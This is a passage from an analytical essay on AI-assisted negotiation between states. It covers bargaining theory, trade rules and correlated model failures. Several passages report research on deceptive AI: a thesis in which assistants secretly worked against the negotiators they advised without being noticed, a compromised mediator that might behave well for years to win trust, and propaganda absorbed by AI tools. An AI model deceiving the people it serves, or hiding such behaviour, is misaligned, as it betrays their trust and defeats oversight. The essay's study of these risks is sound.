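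The delegates at least showed no sign of exploiting anyone. Players who never used the delegate for a proposal gained slightly more than people in the earlier study without AI, although the difference could be due to chance. So help for one side doesn't have to come at the other's expense.

Diplomats would probably prefer advice to delegation, as most of the players did. An ambassador has to answer for a bad agreement, and no minister would accept the AI as an excuse. If advice adds nothing to the total, governments would tolerate only the kind of help that does least for the pair. But Rana's executives also used AI for advice, and they reported large joint gains. Time may explain some of the difference. The executives had an hour to consider the AI's advice, while Zhu and colleagues gave players 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the AI took about ten of those seconds to respond. States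 prepare for talks over weeks or months, which is closer to the executives' situation.

### What governments do with AI now

On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy and the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, told a conference in Moscow that AI helps him prepare for peace talks with Ukraine. According to РБК-Україна's *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною*, he said he asks it how a deal could better reflect Russia's position and argue more convincingly for its concerns. The AI is helping only one side here, and Dmitriev's stated purpose is to get that side a larger share. A clearer account of Russia's concerns could also reveal a trade that suits both sides, but Dmitriev didn't claim that it had.

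Other governments mostly use AI for office work. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025), a report by a former diplomat for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes diplomats using it to write briefings, study their counterparts' biographies, draft bilateral agreements and test their arguments before a meeting. Many have had to teach themselves to use it. Britain's Foreign Office has a system that drafts replies to routine emails about lost passports, and Ukraine's foreign ministry has an AI-generated spokesperson for consular announcements.

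The more ambitious negotiating tools in Slunkin's report are proposals. He suggests the US State Department could build a "virtual twin" of a foreign negotiator to practise against, or have two AI agents play out thousands of versions of a negotiation and estimate how much each concession raises the chance of a deal. These tools would serve one side, but a good simulation might help both by revealing a package the other state would welcome. A negotiator who understands the other side's priorities can offer a trade as easily as exploit a weakness.

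A different problem for small delegations is that they can't read everything. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* reports that climate talks can involve more than 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages of documents. In July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn to try a system that interviewed them, organised their priorities and looked for common ground. Participants' feedback suggested that it had cut their coordination time by 60%. The founders of the company that built the system wrote the article and don't describe a comparison group.

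The Bonn trial comes closest to shared mediation, because several states used one system to find out where they agreed. But they were preparing a common position for talks with others and had little reason to hide things from each other. In none of these cases did two opposing states confide in the same AI mediator. More evidence about everyday use may come in January, when the AI Negotiation Forum plans to discuss its October and November 2026 survey of negotiators and diplomats.

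### A deal also has to last

In the experiments, a deal was final once both sides accepted it. States usually have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) therefore divides cooperation between states into two stages. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt. Then they have to enforce the deal they chose, even though each could gain temporarily by cheating while the other complies.

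In Fearon's model, a state that cheats enjoys the benefits until the other side notices, after which cooperation ends for good. Complying is worthwhile for a state if

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)],

where *z* is what the deal gives it each year, *a* is what it gets each year while cheating, *c* is what it loses each year once cooperation has collapsed, Δ is how long the other side takes to notice and respond, and *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future. The deal lasts only if this holds for both states.

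Suppose *a* is 2, *c* is 1 and both states discount the future at 10% a year. A deal that gives each state 0.5 a year will hold if each can detect cheating within about 6.9 years. If one state's AI assistant wins it a split of 0.8 to 0.2, the other state has less to lose by cheating, and the limit falls to about 5.1 years. Different assumptions would change these numbers but not the direction of the effect. An assistant that only one state has can therefore make the agreement more fragile by winning a larger share, which may leave even that state worse off.

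Enforcement also determines which negotiations are worth having. If neither state expects a deal to hold, neither has a reason to bargain seriously, even if an AI system finds them excellent terms. Better bargaining tools should help most where states can already see whether the other side is complying. Where they can't, AI that helps verify compliance would be more useful than AI that helps negotiate terms.

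Fearon also found that caring about the future makes deals easier to enforce but harder to reach. States that value the future more will hold out longer for better terms in an agreement that will last for decades. Suppose the only possible deals split the benefits 60–40 in favor of one state or the other. If neither state gives way immediately, the expected delay is about nine months when they discount the future at 10% a year, and about seven years at 1%.

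Fearon allows only two deals in his model partly because new offers are hard for real leaders to make. Ministries and interest groups have to agree on each one before it goes to the other side. A mediator could suggest a third deal of 0.5 each, and AI can draft it in seconds, but the finance ministry may still need six months to accept it, and a legislature may then refuse to ratify it.

An assistant could help with a government's talks at home by checking a draft against each ministry's known objections. But confidential mediation could make those talks harder. A parliament that has to approve a treaty will ask why its negotiators conceded, for example, on the timing of water releases. The government can't explain the concession if it was based on secret information a mediator had about the other side.

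### Why states fail to settle

When states fail to reach a deal, the worst result is war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) considers three reasons rational leaders might fight instead of settling: private information, an inability to commit to a deal, and disputes over things that cannot be divided.

The first is the most promising for a mediator. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) sets out a simple bargaining model of how it works. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 20% of its value. The challenger would have a 50% chance of winning if its army is weak and 70% if it is strong, so a weak challenger would settle for 40 and a strong one for 56. The defender doesn't know which it faces, but thinks the challenger has a 60% chance of being weak.

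An offer of 56 guarantees peace and leaves the defender with 44. An offer of 40 leaves it with 60 if the challenger is weak, but leads to war if the challenger is strong, in which case the defender can expect 24. The lower offer is worth 45.6 on average, so the defender makes it and accepts a 40% chance of war.

The strong challenger would like to prove its strength and collect 56 without fighting. But a weak challenger would also claim to be strong, so the claim alone proves nothing. Telling a mediator privately doesn't help either, because a weak challenger would lie to the mediator too, just as Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyers and sellers mislead their broker. A mediator could do more if it could check the claim, perhaps by examining secret evidence about the army and reporting only whether it supports the higher demand, but the challenger would then have to show its military secrets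 to a machine.

AI might be more useful against ordinary mistakes. Fearon sets aside wars that begin because leaders are biased or misunderstand what they are doing. An AI adviser that points out a neglected compromise could prevent some of these wars, even if it can't make rational rivals honest.

Commitment problems are much harder for a mediator to fix. Suppose the same territory yields 100 now and 100 in ten years, when the balance of power will have reversed. The state that is stronger today has a 90% chance of winning a war now, and the winner would keep the territory for both periods. War would destroy 20% of the territory's value, so the stronger state can expect 144 from fighting. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 today. In ten years, its rival will have the 90% chance of winning and will demand at least 72, leaving at most 28. Peace is therefore worth at most 128 to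 the stronger state, so it attacks.

Both states in this example know everything and can see a deal better than war. If the rising state promised to leave its neighbour 50 in ten years, the neighbour would get 150 in total and the rising state 50, compared with 144 and 16 from war. But once the rising state is strong, it will have a strong incentive to break the promise. A mediator can easily find these terms, but it can't make the neighbour believe the promise. At best it might suggest terms that rely less on trust, such as dividing a large concession into small steps so that neither side ever has much to gain by cheating.

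Powell argues that commitment problems explain long wars better than private information does, because after a few years of fighting both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve. He also points out that more information can make war more likely. In 1939, Britain grew more certain that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. A mediator that accurately reported Hitler's aims might have made the war start sooner.

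The war in Ukraine seems to involve a commitment problem too. 24 Канал's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026) reports Dmitriev's remarks alongside an assessment from Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, that Russia fears a build-up of forces near its borders while Ukraine won't accept a peace without guarantees against another attack. Better arguments for either position won't provide those guarantees. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* predicts that commitment problems will also matter most in a race to build superhuman AI, because a state that expects its rival to become overwhelmingly powerful may prefer to strike first.

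Fearon finds indivisible issues the least convincing of his three explanations. His example is which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. Two princes can't split the throne, but states can usually pay the loser or add another issue to the deal, and a mediator that is good at devising such deals could help. Powell replies that even a coin toss would be better for both sides than a war. But the loser may refuse to accept the result, which turns the dispute back into a commitment problem.

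### Secrets and foreign models

An AI mediator between states will miss some trades if governments withhold classified information from it. But sharing that information would make the mediator a very valuable target for foreign spies, who are better equipped than the entrant in the MIT competition who used prompt injection. States might reasonably begin by giving a mediator only what they would tell a trusted human envoy.

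States also have to decide whose model to use. In a master's thesis, Voo (2026) tested AI assistants that secretly worked against the negotiators they were advising. People with a hostile assistant were significantly less successful, and they consistently failed to notice the deception. Professional diplomats might be more suspicious than Voo's participants, but a slightly unhelpful model would be hard for anyone to detect.

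So governments will probably prefer models built in their own countries. Dmitriev didn't name the model he uses, but Life.ru's *Дмитриев допустил использование российских нейросетей на переговорах* (2026) reports that he told journalists Russian models could help prepare talks and draft diplomatic agreements. A home-built model can still be influenced from outside. Slunkin cites a NewsGuard report that found ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network 33% of the time. Russia could do this without building or hacking the tools, by publishing enough propaganda for them to absorb.

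National models work well enough for one-sided assistants, since each state can pick its own. A shared mediator needs a model that both states accept, and most of the strongest models come from American or Chinese companies. Two states that distrust neither country could use one of these, but the United States and China would struggle to find a capable model from a third country. Letting both sides inspect the mediator's code would only partly help, because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers that inspectors can't interpret just by reading them. The states could also run two mediators, one from each country, and consider only the packages that both recommend. This would limit the effect of any bias a model has towards its maker, but it would also exclude some good proposals.

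### How little anyone has tested

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) reviews research on how well AI performs in foreign policy. The search screened 79,954 records, most of them titles and abstracts of papers published between 2018 and April 2026, and found only 12 directly relevant ones. Seven of these used strategy games such as Diplomacy. The other five covered subjects such as battlefield decisions, the risk of escalation and bias about disputed territory. None was about whether AI helps two states reach a better agreement.

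The search could have missed relevant work inside papers with unrelated abstracts, and governments may run secret tests, but the gap is too wide for a few missed papers to change it much. The gap is also understandable. In an experiment, researchers can assign points to each issue and calculate the joint gain. A government wants security, money, legitimacy and re-election, and its ministers may disagree about how to trade one for another. Nobody can rerun a peace conference without the AI to see what would have happened. The best data would come from real negotiations, but that is the data states are least willing to publish.

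Pozniak and Sania note that researchers rarely measure how long an agreement lasts after the parties sign it, though a treaty that collapses within a year may be worth less than a more modest one that survives. They also warn that if many ministries depend on the same few companies, one flaw in a model could mislead several governments at once. Each pair's gain would then depend on a supplier that other pairs also use, even if their agreements are unrelated.

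### Starting with small deals

Supporters of AI negotiation can reply that states could start with smaller matters than missiles or disputed borders. Two fisheries ministries, for example, could ask a mediator to suggest opening dates for the season. They would have few secrets to protect, and their own experts could check the proposal in an afternoon. If they asked only after signing a deal, as Yang and Nyarko's negotiators did, a bad suggestion would waste little more than the time they spent reading it.

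Agreements on some subjects also need very little enforcement. Fearon gives air traffic guidelines as a rare example of an agreement that largely enforces itself, since an airline gains nothing by surprising other aircraft. The commitment problems that make wartime mediation fail hardly arise in air traffic.

Pozniak and Sania, who aim to test AI rather than promote it, offer a practical way to begin. They would divide foreign policy into limited tasks, such as checking a draft treaty for ambiguous clauses or tracking whether a state has kept its obligations, with a named official responsible for each decision. Researchers could then compare officials who use AI with officials who don't. If two governments allowed this for a series of minor agreements, they could produce the first decent estimate of how much a pair of real states gains from using AI.

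Success in small negotiations would be weak evidence of how an AI mediator would perform in large ones, because hardly anyone would hack a mediator or invent an elaborate lie to move a fishing season by a week. A state might even let a compromised model behave perfectly for years so that its rival came to rely on it. But two ministries can still benefit from using the system to agree on a better fishing season, even if no government ever trusts it in talks over nuclear weapons.

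## When can the gains of separate pairs be summed?

Two fisheries ministries that agree on a better season gain from it whether or not any other states are negotiating. The example of the ten states added up the gains of such pairs, but it assumed that every pair gains the same amount, that the tool costs nothing to adopt, and that no deal affects another.

### Trade as a collection of two-country games

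*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) describes a model of trade in which the gains of separate pairs add up exactly. In the model, *N* identical countries all trade with one another, and each country decides whether to put a tariff on each partner's goods. Within a pair, a country gets *a* if only it imposes a tariff, *b* if neither does, *c* if both do, and *d* if only its partner does, where *a* > *b* > *c* > *d*. A country is better off imposing a tariff whatever its partner does, but if both impose one, each gets *c* when it could have had *b*. Each pair therefore plays its own prisoners' dilemma.

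The countries can escape by joining a trade agreement. Members drop their tariffs against each other and keep them against everyone else. If *h* other countries have joined, a member gets

*hb* + (*N* − *h* − 1)*c*,

while a country that stays outside gets (*N* − 1)*c*. The gain from membership is the difference, *h*(*b* − *c*).

So one partner is enough to make membership worthwhile, and each further partner adds the same amount. In one version of an experiment based on the model, Barrett and Dannenberg set *N* at 5, *b* at 3 and *c* at 0. A member then gets 3 from one partner, 6 from two and 12 from all four. A country that joins before anyone else neither gains nor loses anything, and Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that every country will join.

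Punishment also works pair by pair. If a member brings back its tariff against one partner, that partner can retaliate without involving anyone else. Barrett and Dannenberg call this direct reciprocity, and they argue that it makes cooperation easier on trade than on climate change, where no country can withhold a stable climate from a single country that cheats.

### A formula for the gain per pair

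In the trade model, two countries that join are certain to drop their tariffs. Two states that adopt an AI mediator may still fail to agree, so a version of the model for negotiation has to include the chance of a deal:

gain per pair = *p*₁*v*₁ − *p*₀*v*₀.

Here *p*₀ is the chance that the two states reach a deal unaided and *v*₀ is the joint gain if they do. With AI support, the chance is *p*₁ and the joint gain is *v*₁.

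Suppose the two states in the dam dispute have a 60% chance of reaching their deal worth 5 without help. With AI support, they have a 75% chance of reaching the better deal worth 7. The expected gain per pair is 0.75 × 7 − 0.6 × 5, or 2.25. Improving only the terms would have produced a gain of 1.2, and improving only the odds would have produced 0.75. The remaining 0.3 comes from improving both together.

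The gain can also be negative. If AI support led both states to hold out for an ideal package, and their chance of a deal fell to 40%, they would be slightly worse off even though the package would be better.

Experiments often measure only part of this formula. Yang and Nyarko introduced their AI intermediary after the negotiators had already made a deal, so it could raise the value of a deal but not the chance of one. That chance was already high, since 319 of the 344 participants reached an agreement. In Hale and Gratch's angrier disputes, more than half of the unaided talks broke down, so a tool could have produced large gains just by helping more pairs reach a deal, without improving anyone's terms.

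The total benefit is the sum of this gain over all pairs in which both states use the tool. Pairs with only one user count as zero, which may be too pessimistic, since an assistant on one side sometimes finds a trade that helps both. If every pair gains the same amount, the total is proportional to the number of pairs, as it was for the ten states, so it rises roughly with the square of the number of adopters. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, and 97 of them form 4,656, so adoption by about half of the members would produce about a quarter of the benefit of universal adoption.

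### Pairs of very different value

Engineers have had a similar argument about communications networks. Around 1980, Bob Metcalfe told customers for Ethernet, a technology for connecting computers, that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* (2006), he conceded that nobody had tested this rule numerically and suggested that the value of each connection might fall once a network gets very large, as it does for people who receive too much email. Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, estimated that the value of a network with *n* users grows more slowly, in proportion to *n* log *n*.

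Growth like this can occur when each user has a few valuable connections and many of little value. Suppose a state's most important partner is worth 1 to it, the next 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on through all 192 possible partners. Together they are worth about 5.8, and the top ten account for half of that. Such a state can get most of its benefit early if its most important partners adopt early.

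The danger of war is even more concentrated. According to *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2008), strategic rivals, which are pairs of states that stay unusually hostile to each other over time, were on opposite sides in 58 of the 75 wars since 1816, including 21 of the 23 since 1945. Echevarria (2026) attributes about 80% of history's wars to rivals and judges that a rivalry's chance of ending peacefully is only slightly better than even.

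One rivalry can account for most of the total gain. Suppose that 44 of the ten states' 45 pairs still gain 2 each from AI support. The last pair are rivals, and a settlement between them would be worth 1,000 because it would prevent a war. If AI support raises their chance of settling by ten percentage points, their expected gain is 100, compared with 88 for the other 44 pairs together.

| States taking part | Total gain | Share of the maximum |
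|---|---|---|
| All ten | 188 | 100% |
| Only the two rivals | 100 | 53% |
| Everyone except one rival | 72 | 38% |
| Everyone except both rivals | 56 | 30% |

The benefit is still additive here, because any pair can gain without the others. But the two rivals alone get more than half of the total benefit, while nine of the ten states get only 38% if the missing one is a rival. When all the pairs were equal, nine states got 80%. The number of governments that have adopted a tool could therefore be a very poor guide to how much good it is doing.

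The table's figures depend on AI being useful to rivals, which there are good reasons to doubt. Rivals have the most to hide from a mediator, and many of their disputes involve promises that neither side can trust, a problem that better terms won't fix. If AI raised their chance of settling by only one percentage point, the rivalry would contribute 10 to a total of 98, and one rival's refusal would reduce the total by about a quarter rather than 62%. Although the stakes in a rivalry are easy to see, nobody has good evidence on how much AI changes the chance of a settlement.

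### How costs can bring back a threshold

In the trade model, joining takes no money or effort. But a foreign ministry that adopts an AI mediator has to train its staff, protect its data and convince its legislature that the system is safe, most of it before the first negotiation.

Suppose adoption costs a state 3.5, and each partner that also uses the tool is worth 1 to it.

| States using the tool | Partners for each state | Gain for each state after costs |
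|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.5 |

A state needs four partners with the tool to come out ahead, so five states could profitably start together but four could not. The benefit now has a threshold, even though each negotiation is as separate as before. Two outcomes are stable, because no state wants to be the first to pay for the tool if nobody has it, and none wants to give it up if all ten do.

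A single important partner can remove the problem. If two states have a dispute in which AI support is worth 5 to each of them, each gains 1.5 after costs, whatever other states do. Two such pairs, adopting for their own benefit, would be enough to bring in the rest. Once those four states have the tool, a fifth state would have four partners, worth a total of 4 to it against a cost of 3.5. A sixth would have five partners, and so on.

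States may also adopt too slowly because each may consider only its own gain from joining and not what its partners would gain. Suppose three states already use the tool and a fourth is deciding. It would gain 3 and pay 3.5, so it refuses, although its three partners would have gained a total of 3. If each partner contributed 0.25 to its costs, the fourth state would pay 2.75 and join, and all four would be better off. A wealthy state that wants to negotiate with poorer neighbours might find it worthwhile to pay for their training.

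Falling prices also help. Metcalfe used the same reasoning to calculate a network's critical mass, the size at which its value starts to exceed its cost. If each user's connection costs *C* and each link between users is worth *A*, the critical mass is *C*/*A* users. His company sold its first Ethernet card in 1980 for $5,000, and two years later the price was $1,000, which made much smaller networks worth building. The computing cost of a mediator should fall similarly. But cheaper computing won't make a legislature approve a treaty sooner, and for most governments, approval and security probably cost more than the software.

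### Cheaper negotiations and crowded ministries

Each negotiation also has transaction costs, the economists' term for the effort of finding partners, agreeing terms, writing contracts and checking compliance. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could cut these costs dramatically. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs explain much of how people organise business.

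They expect AI agents to take over work that people now do themselves or hire someone to do, and also to make it worthwhile to attempt things that nobody would have bothered with. For states, the second effect could add many deals. If a minor agreement on border crossings is worth 1 to two states but negotiating it would take officials' time worth 2, they will leave it alone. If AI reduces that figure to 0.4, they gain 0.6 from an agreement that would otherwise not exist. A pair of friendly neighbours might have dozens of small matters like this.

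Shahidi and colleagues also note that computing power limits an AI agent more than time does. It can start talks early, hold many at once and keep going longer than a person would. More patience isn't always useful, since in Fearon's model of bargaining, states that care more about the future hold out longer before they agree. But an AI agent that can work on forty drafts at once removes one of the usual limits on what a small foreign ministry can attempt.

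The people on the other side still have to read the drafts. Shahidi and colleagues warn that AI can cause congestion, as in hiring. When job seekers use AI to write tailored applications with almost no effort, employers receive far more of them and have more trouble finding the right candidate. Each applicant has a good reason to use the tool, but together they make the process worse. The sources for this example, a newspaper report and a paper that one of Shahidi's group co-wrote, are not about diplomacy, but ministers and legislatures seem at least as easy to overwhelm as recruiters.

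Congestion slows the growth of the total. Suppose each of the ten states can properly consider only four agreements a year. Together they can conclude at most 20 deals instead of 45, so at a gain of 2 per deal the total is at most 40 instead of 90. Doubling the number of states would only double the number of deals. The loss is smaller if pairs differ in value, because each ministry can put its most valuable negotiations first, although the other side may have different priorities.

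Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to respond to large amounts of AI-written content by charging for posts or limiting them. Governments could similarly accept, say, one formal proposal from each partner every season, so that partners would send only the ideas they cared about most. Governments could also use AI to sort incoming proposals, which would save time but let an AI system decide which offers a minister never sees.

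### Deals that use the same resource

Even with unlimited staff, a state can't give the same thing to two partners. Suppose a state can spare 100 megawatts of electricity from its dam in winter and promises 70 to each of two neighbours. Each deal looks excellent by itself, but the state can't keep both. Its own officials ought to notice the conflict, but two confidential mediators, each working with one pair, would not, because neither would know about the other's deal. The sum of the two gains would overstate what the three states could get.

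Deals can also make each other more valuable. A railway across three countries needs an agreement at both borders, and one agreement may be worthless without the other. Adding up what each deal is worth alone would then understate the total. In both cases, the two-party gains have no fixed values to add up, and effects on states outside a deal complicate the sum further.

Governments have kept obligations separate on a large scale, though. Many pairs of countries have tax treaties that settle which of them may tax what. More than 100 countries and jurisdictions negotiated the BEPS Convention, which updates these treaties to make it harder for multinational companies to avoid tax. Regfollower reports that after 90 jurisdictions had ratified or otherwise accepted it, the convention had modified over 1,600 treaties, with about 400 more to follow once the remaining signatories ratified. The changes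 to those 1,600 treaties took effect before the remaining signatories had ratified.

Ninety jurisdictions form 4,005 pairs, so the convention had changed a treaty for only about 40% of them. A realistic estimate of the gains from AI-assisted negotiation should likewise count only the pairs that have something to negotiate, which may be far fewer than all possible pairs.

A pair's deals can also affect each other over time. According to the 2008 study of rivalries, what rivals do to each other depends on what they have done before and what they expect later. One successful settlement could make the next one easier, or one betrayal could ruin ten years of talks. Estimating the gain from a whole relationship is therefore safer than multiplying one year's gain by the number of years.

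### When every pair uses the same model

If all ten states use the same AI model and it is bad at fishing disputes, every pair with a fishing dispute gets the same bad help. Suppose the tool has a 10% chance of failing in any given negotiation, and a failure reduces that pair's gain from 2 to zero. If the failures are independent, an average of about 4 or 5 of the 45 pairs will lose their gain, and the total will usually be between 73 and 89. If all the failures come from one shared flaw, the total has a 90% chance of being 90 and a 10% chance of being zero.

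The average is 81 in both cases. Correlated failures raise the risk of losing everything at once, but they don't change the expected sum as long as the estimate for each pair already allows for them. That risk may reduce the total indirectly. Diplomats can rescue four failed negotiations in a year but perhaps not 45, and governments that watch every mediation fail in the same month may abandon the tool.

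Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for this effect. If *N* errors each have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

Only the first part shrinks as *N* grows. In the example, if failures were independent, the share of failed negotiations would vary by about 4.5 percentage points with 45 pairs and by only 0.2 points with 18,528. If the failures had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 21 points in both cases, so adding more pairs would barely reduce the risk.

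Ross and colleagues tested this idea in simulated financial markets. They gave seven AI models 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of each model's behaviour that wasn't a response to mispricing. More capable models behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices tracked an asset's true value better in markets with more of them. But when they all read the same misleading commentary, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market without AI.

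These results can't be applied directly to diplomacy, because traders all affect a single price, whereas a bad deal over one river doesn't directly affect a deal over another. The part about misleading commentary is still worrying, because propaganda like the false claims that NewsGuard found in AI tools could mislead many governments at once.

Bargaining failures could spread in the same way. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) summarises research in which some AI agents in consumer markets ignored their users' budget limits or reached deadlock even though both sides would have gained from a deal. It also reports that bargaining biases persist in more advanced models. An AI delegate that offers more than its government authorised embarrasses one ministry, but if fifty ministries use the same delegate, their rivals will learn how to provoke the mistake.

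### Would different models fail differently?

Two states that choose different suppliers may still find that their tools fail at the same time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks from the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

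*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, although three competing companies built the models.

But these figures probably exaggerate the problem. If two sensible forecasters both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will match perfectly on every toss, though neither has copied the other or made a mistake. Wrong answers in a multiple-choice test aren't equally tempting, so two people who had never met and both answered wrongly would also agree more than a third of the time. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measure of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and that this baseline is a choice. Nobody has measured how often different models fail in the same negotiation.

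A shared bias would also affect who gains. If every mediator slightly favours the larger economy, or the side that writes better English, the same states lose each time, whereas with independent errors a state that does badly in one negotiation may do well in the next. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, where each firm picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant whom the models undervalued would have had no other firm to turn to.

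States may end up with the same model even if they understand all this. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises 2021 work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each person using it while leaving society worse off than a mixture of less precise, independent judgments. A foreign ministry will want the best mediator available and has little reason to pick a weaker model so that the rest of the world has more variety. Checking proposals with human experts may be more useful than switching suppliers, because people are less likely to have learned the same mistakes from the same data.

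### Learning from earlier deals

Shared tools can also make the total gain larger than the sum of what each pair would gain separately. Shahidi and colleagues note that someone who buys a house once a decade usually faces professionals who do it every day, and suggest an AI agent could give the buyer experience from millions of transactions. A small state that negotiates a river treaty once in a generation is in a similar position. A mediator that had worked on thirty river disputes would know which clauses tend to cause arguments in a dry year.

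If each completed deal raised the next pair's gain by 1% of the original 2, the 45 pairs would gain about 110 in total rather than 90. The first pair would still gain 2 on its own, so this kind of learning makes wide adoption more valuable but not necessary.

But the mediator has to learn without revealing secrets. It can reuse a well-designed drought clause, but it mustn't reveal how little water an earlier state would have accepted, and an unusual clause may reveal who first agreed to it. Separate national models would protect secrets better, but each would have fewer cases to learn from. Learning would also be slow, because nobody can tell whether a drought clause works until there is a drought.

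## Do deals between two states help or harm the others?

The sum of pairwise gains includes only what the signatories get. A deal can also have third-party effects, which are gains or losses for states that did not sign it. If these effects are mostly losses, the sum overstates the benefit to the world.

Suppose states A and B sign a deal worth 2 in total, 1 to each. A later signs a deal with state C, also worth 2 in total, that eliminates B's gain from the first deal.

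| Deals in force | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A–B and A–C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The first deal is now worth 1 instead of 2, so the total is 3 instead of 4. B bears the whole loss, so A and C would sign even if it were larger. If their deal made B lose 3, perhaps by harming it in ways unconnected with the first deal, the total would fall from 2 to 1, but A and C would each still gain by signing. A mediator that serves only A and C would count a gain of 2 in either case.

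### How a trade deal can hurt an outsider

Economists have studied these effects most closely in trade. Suppose a country charges a tariff of $3 on each imported shirt. Supplier C can deliver a shirt for $10 and supplier B for $11, so shops pay $13 for C's shirts or $14 for B's, and they buy from C. The country then signs a deal with B and drops the tariff on B's shirts only. B's shirts now cost $11 while C's still cost $13, so shops switch to B even though C makes shirts more cheaply, which economists call trade diversion.

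C loses its sales, and the importing country may lose too. Its shoppers save $2 on each shirt, but its treasury loses $3. Lower prices also lead people to buy more shirts, which is a gain, so the result depends on how much new trade the deal creates and how much existing trade it diverts. Governments may sign a deal even if it mostly diverts trade. *The Purpose of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, 2016) lists a wish to pass profits to favoured industries through trade diversion as one possible motive.

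A later deal can also take away benefits that an earlier partner expected. Suppose a country cuts its tariff on B's shirts from 10% to 5% in return for a concession. A year later, it lets C's shirts in free. It has kept its promise to B, but B's exporters now face duty-free competition. Bagwell and Staiger, in *Multilateral trade negotiations, bilateral opportunism and the rules of GATT/WTO*, call this bilateral opportunism. In their model, a home country trades with two foreign ones. If no rules apply and tariffs start at any efficient level, the home country and one partner can always find a further deal that benefits both at the other partner's expense.

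Bagwell and Staiger cite an argument by Schwartz and Sykes (1997) that a country will offer less for a concession if it expects later deals to reduce the concession's value, so fewer good deals get signed. AI could make this worse by making negotiation easier, because each signatory would then have more later deals to worry about.

### Two rules that protect outsiders

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) most-favoured-nation rule limits this problem. A WTO member that lowers a tariff for one country must lower it for every other member. When the rule applies, the country in the example can't let in C's shirts duty-free while still charging 5% on B's.

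This isn't quite enough to protect B. Suppose the country sells wheat to both B and C. It cuts its shirt tariff for both of them, and in return C cuts its tariff on wheat. C now buys more wheat, which pushes up the price, so B pays more for the wheat it imports. Bagwell and Staiger show that this loss can outweigh what B gains from the lower shirt tariff.

The second rule is reciprocity, which requires each side's imports to grow by as much as its exports. This means the deal does not change the price at which the two partners trade with each other. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, B trades at that same price, so it neither gains nor loses. Bagwell and Staiger prove that the two rules together fully protect the outsider in their model, while either rule alone leaves it exposed to harm. When both apply strictly, a deal has no effect on third parties, so the gains of separate pairs can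 be added together.

In practice governments apply both rules loosely. Grossman reports that 267 bilateral and regional trade agreements were in force alongside the WTO's own by February 2016. A country can also complain if a partner's later action unexpectedly reduces the value of a concession, even if the action broke no rule. The United States complained in this way about European tariff preferences for citrus fruit from certain Mediterranean countries, and the European Community complained about a semiconductor deal between the United States and Japan. Bagwell and Staiger regard such complaints as a second line of defence, because settling every case through them would be cumbersome.

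### What happens without the rule

In *Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations*, Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2021) estimated the value of the most-favoured-nation rule in the Uruguay Round, the global trade talks of 1986 to 1994. They built a model of six major countries and five larger regions, fitted it to trade in 1990 and to the tariff cuts governments later made, and simulated the same talks without the rule.

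| Outcome | Change in world real income from 1990 |
|---|---|
| Best possible tariffs | +0.34% |
| Negotiations with the rule | about +0.07% |
| Negotiations without the rule | −0.02% |

Under the rule, outsiders receive every tariff cut without having to offer anything in return, so negotiators stop well short of the best outcome. When the simulated countries could discriminate, they cut tariffs further, but each pair's cuts hurt the others so much that the world ended up slightly worse off than if nobody had negotiated. The strongest countries had the most to gain from dropping the rule, and the weakest had the most to lose.

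When Bagwell and colleagues looked at each pair's deal in isolation, dropping the rule seemed a good idea. Similarly, a researcher could correctly measure each pair's gain from AI-assisted negotiation, find that every gain was positive, and still get the sign of the total wrong by adding them up.

The simulation is limited because it assumes that governments care only about national income, and it covers only the tariff part of the talks. Tariffs are also an unusually bad case for outsiders, because all countries buy and sell at connected prices. A deal about when a dam releases water affects far fewer outsiders, usually only those further down the same river.

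### The treaties that followed 1860

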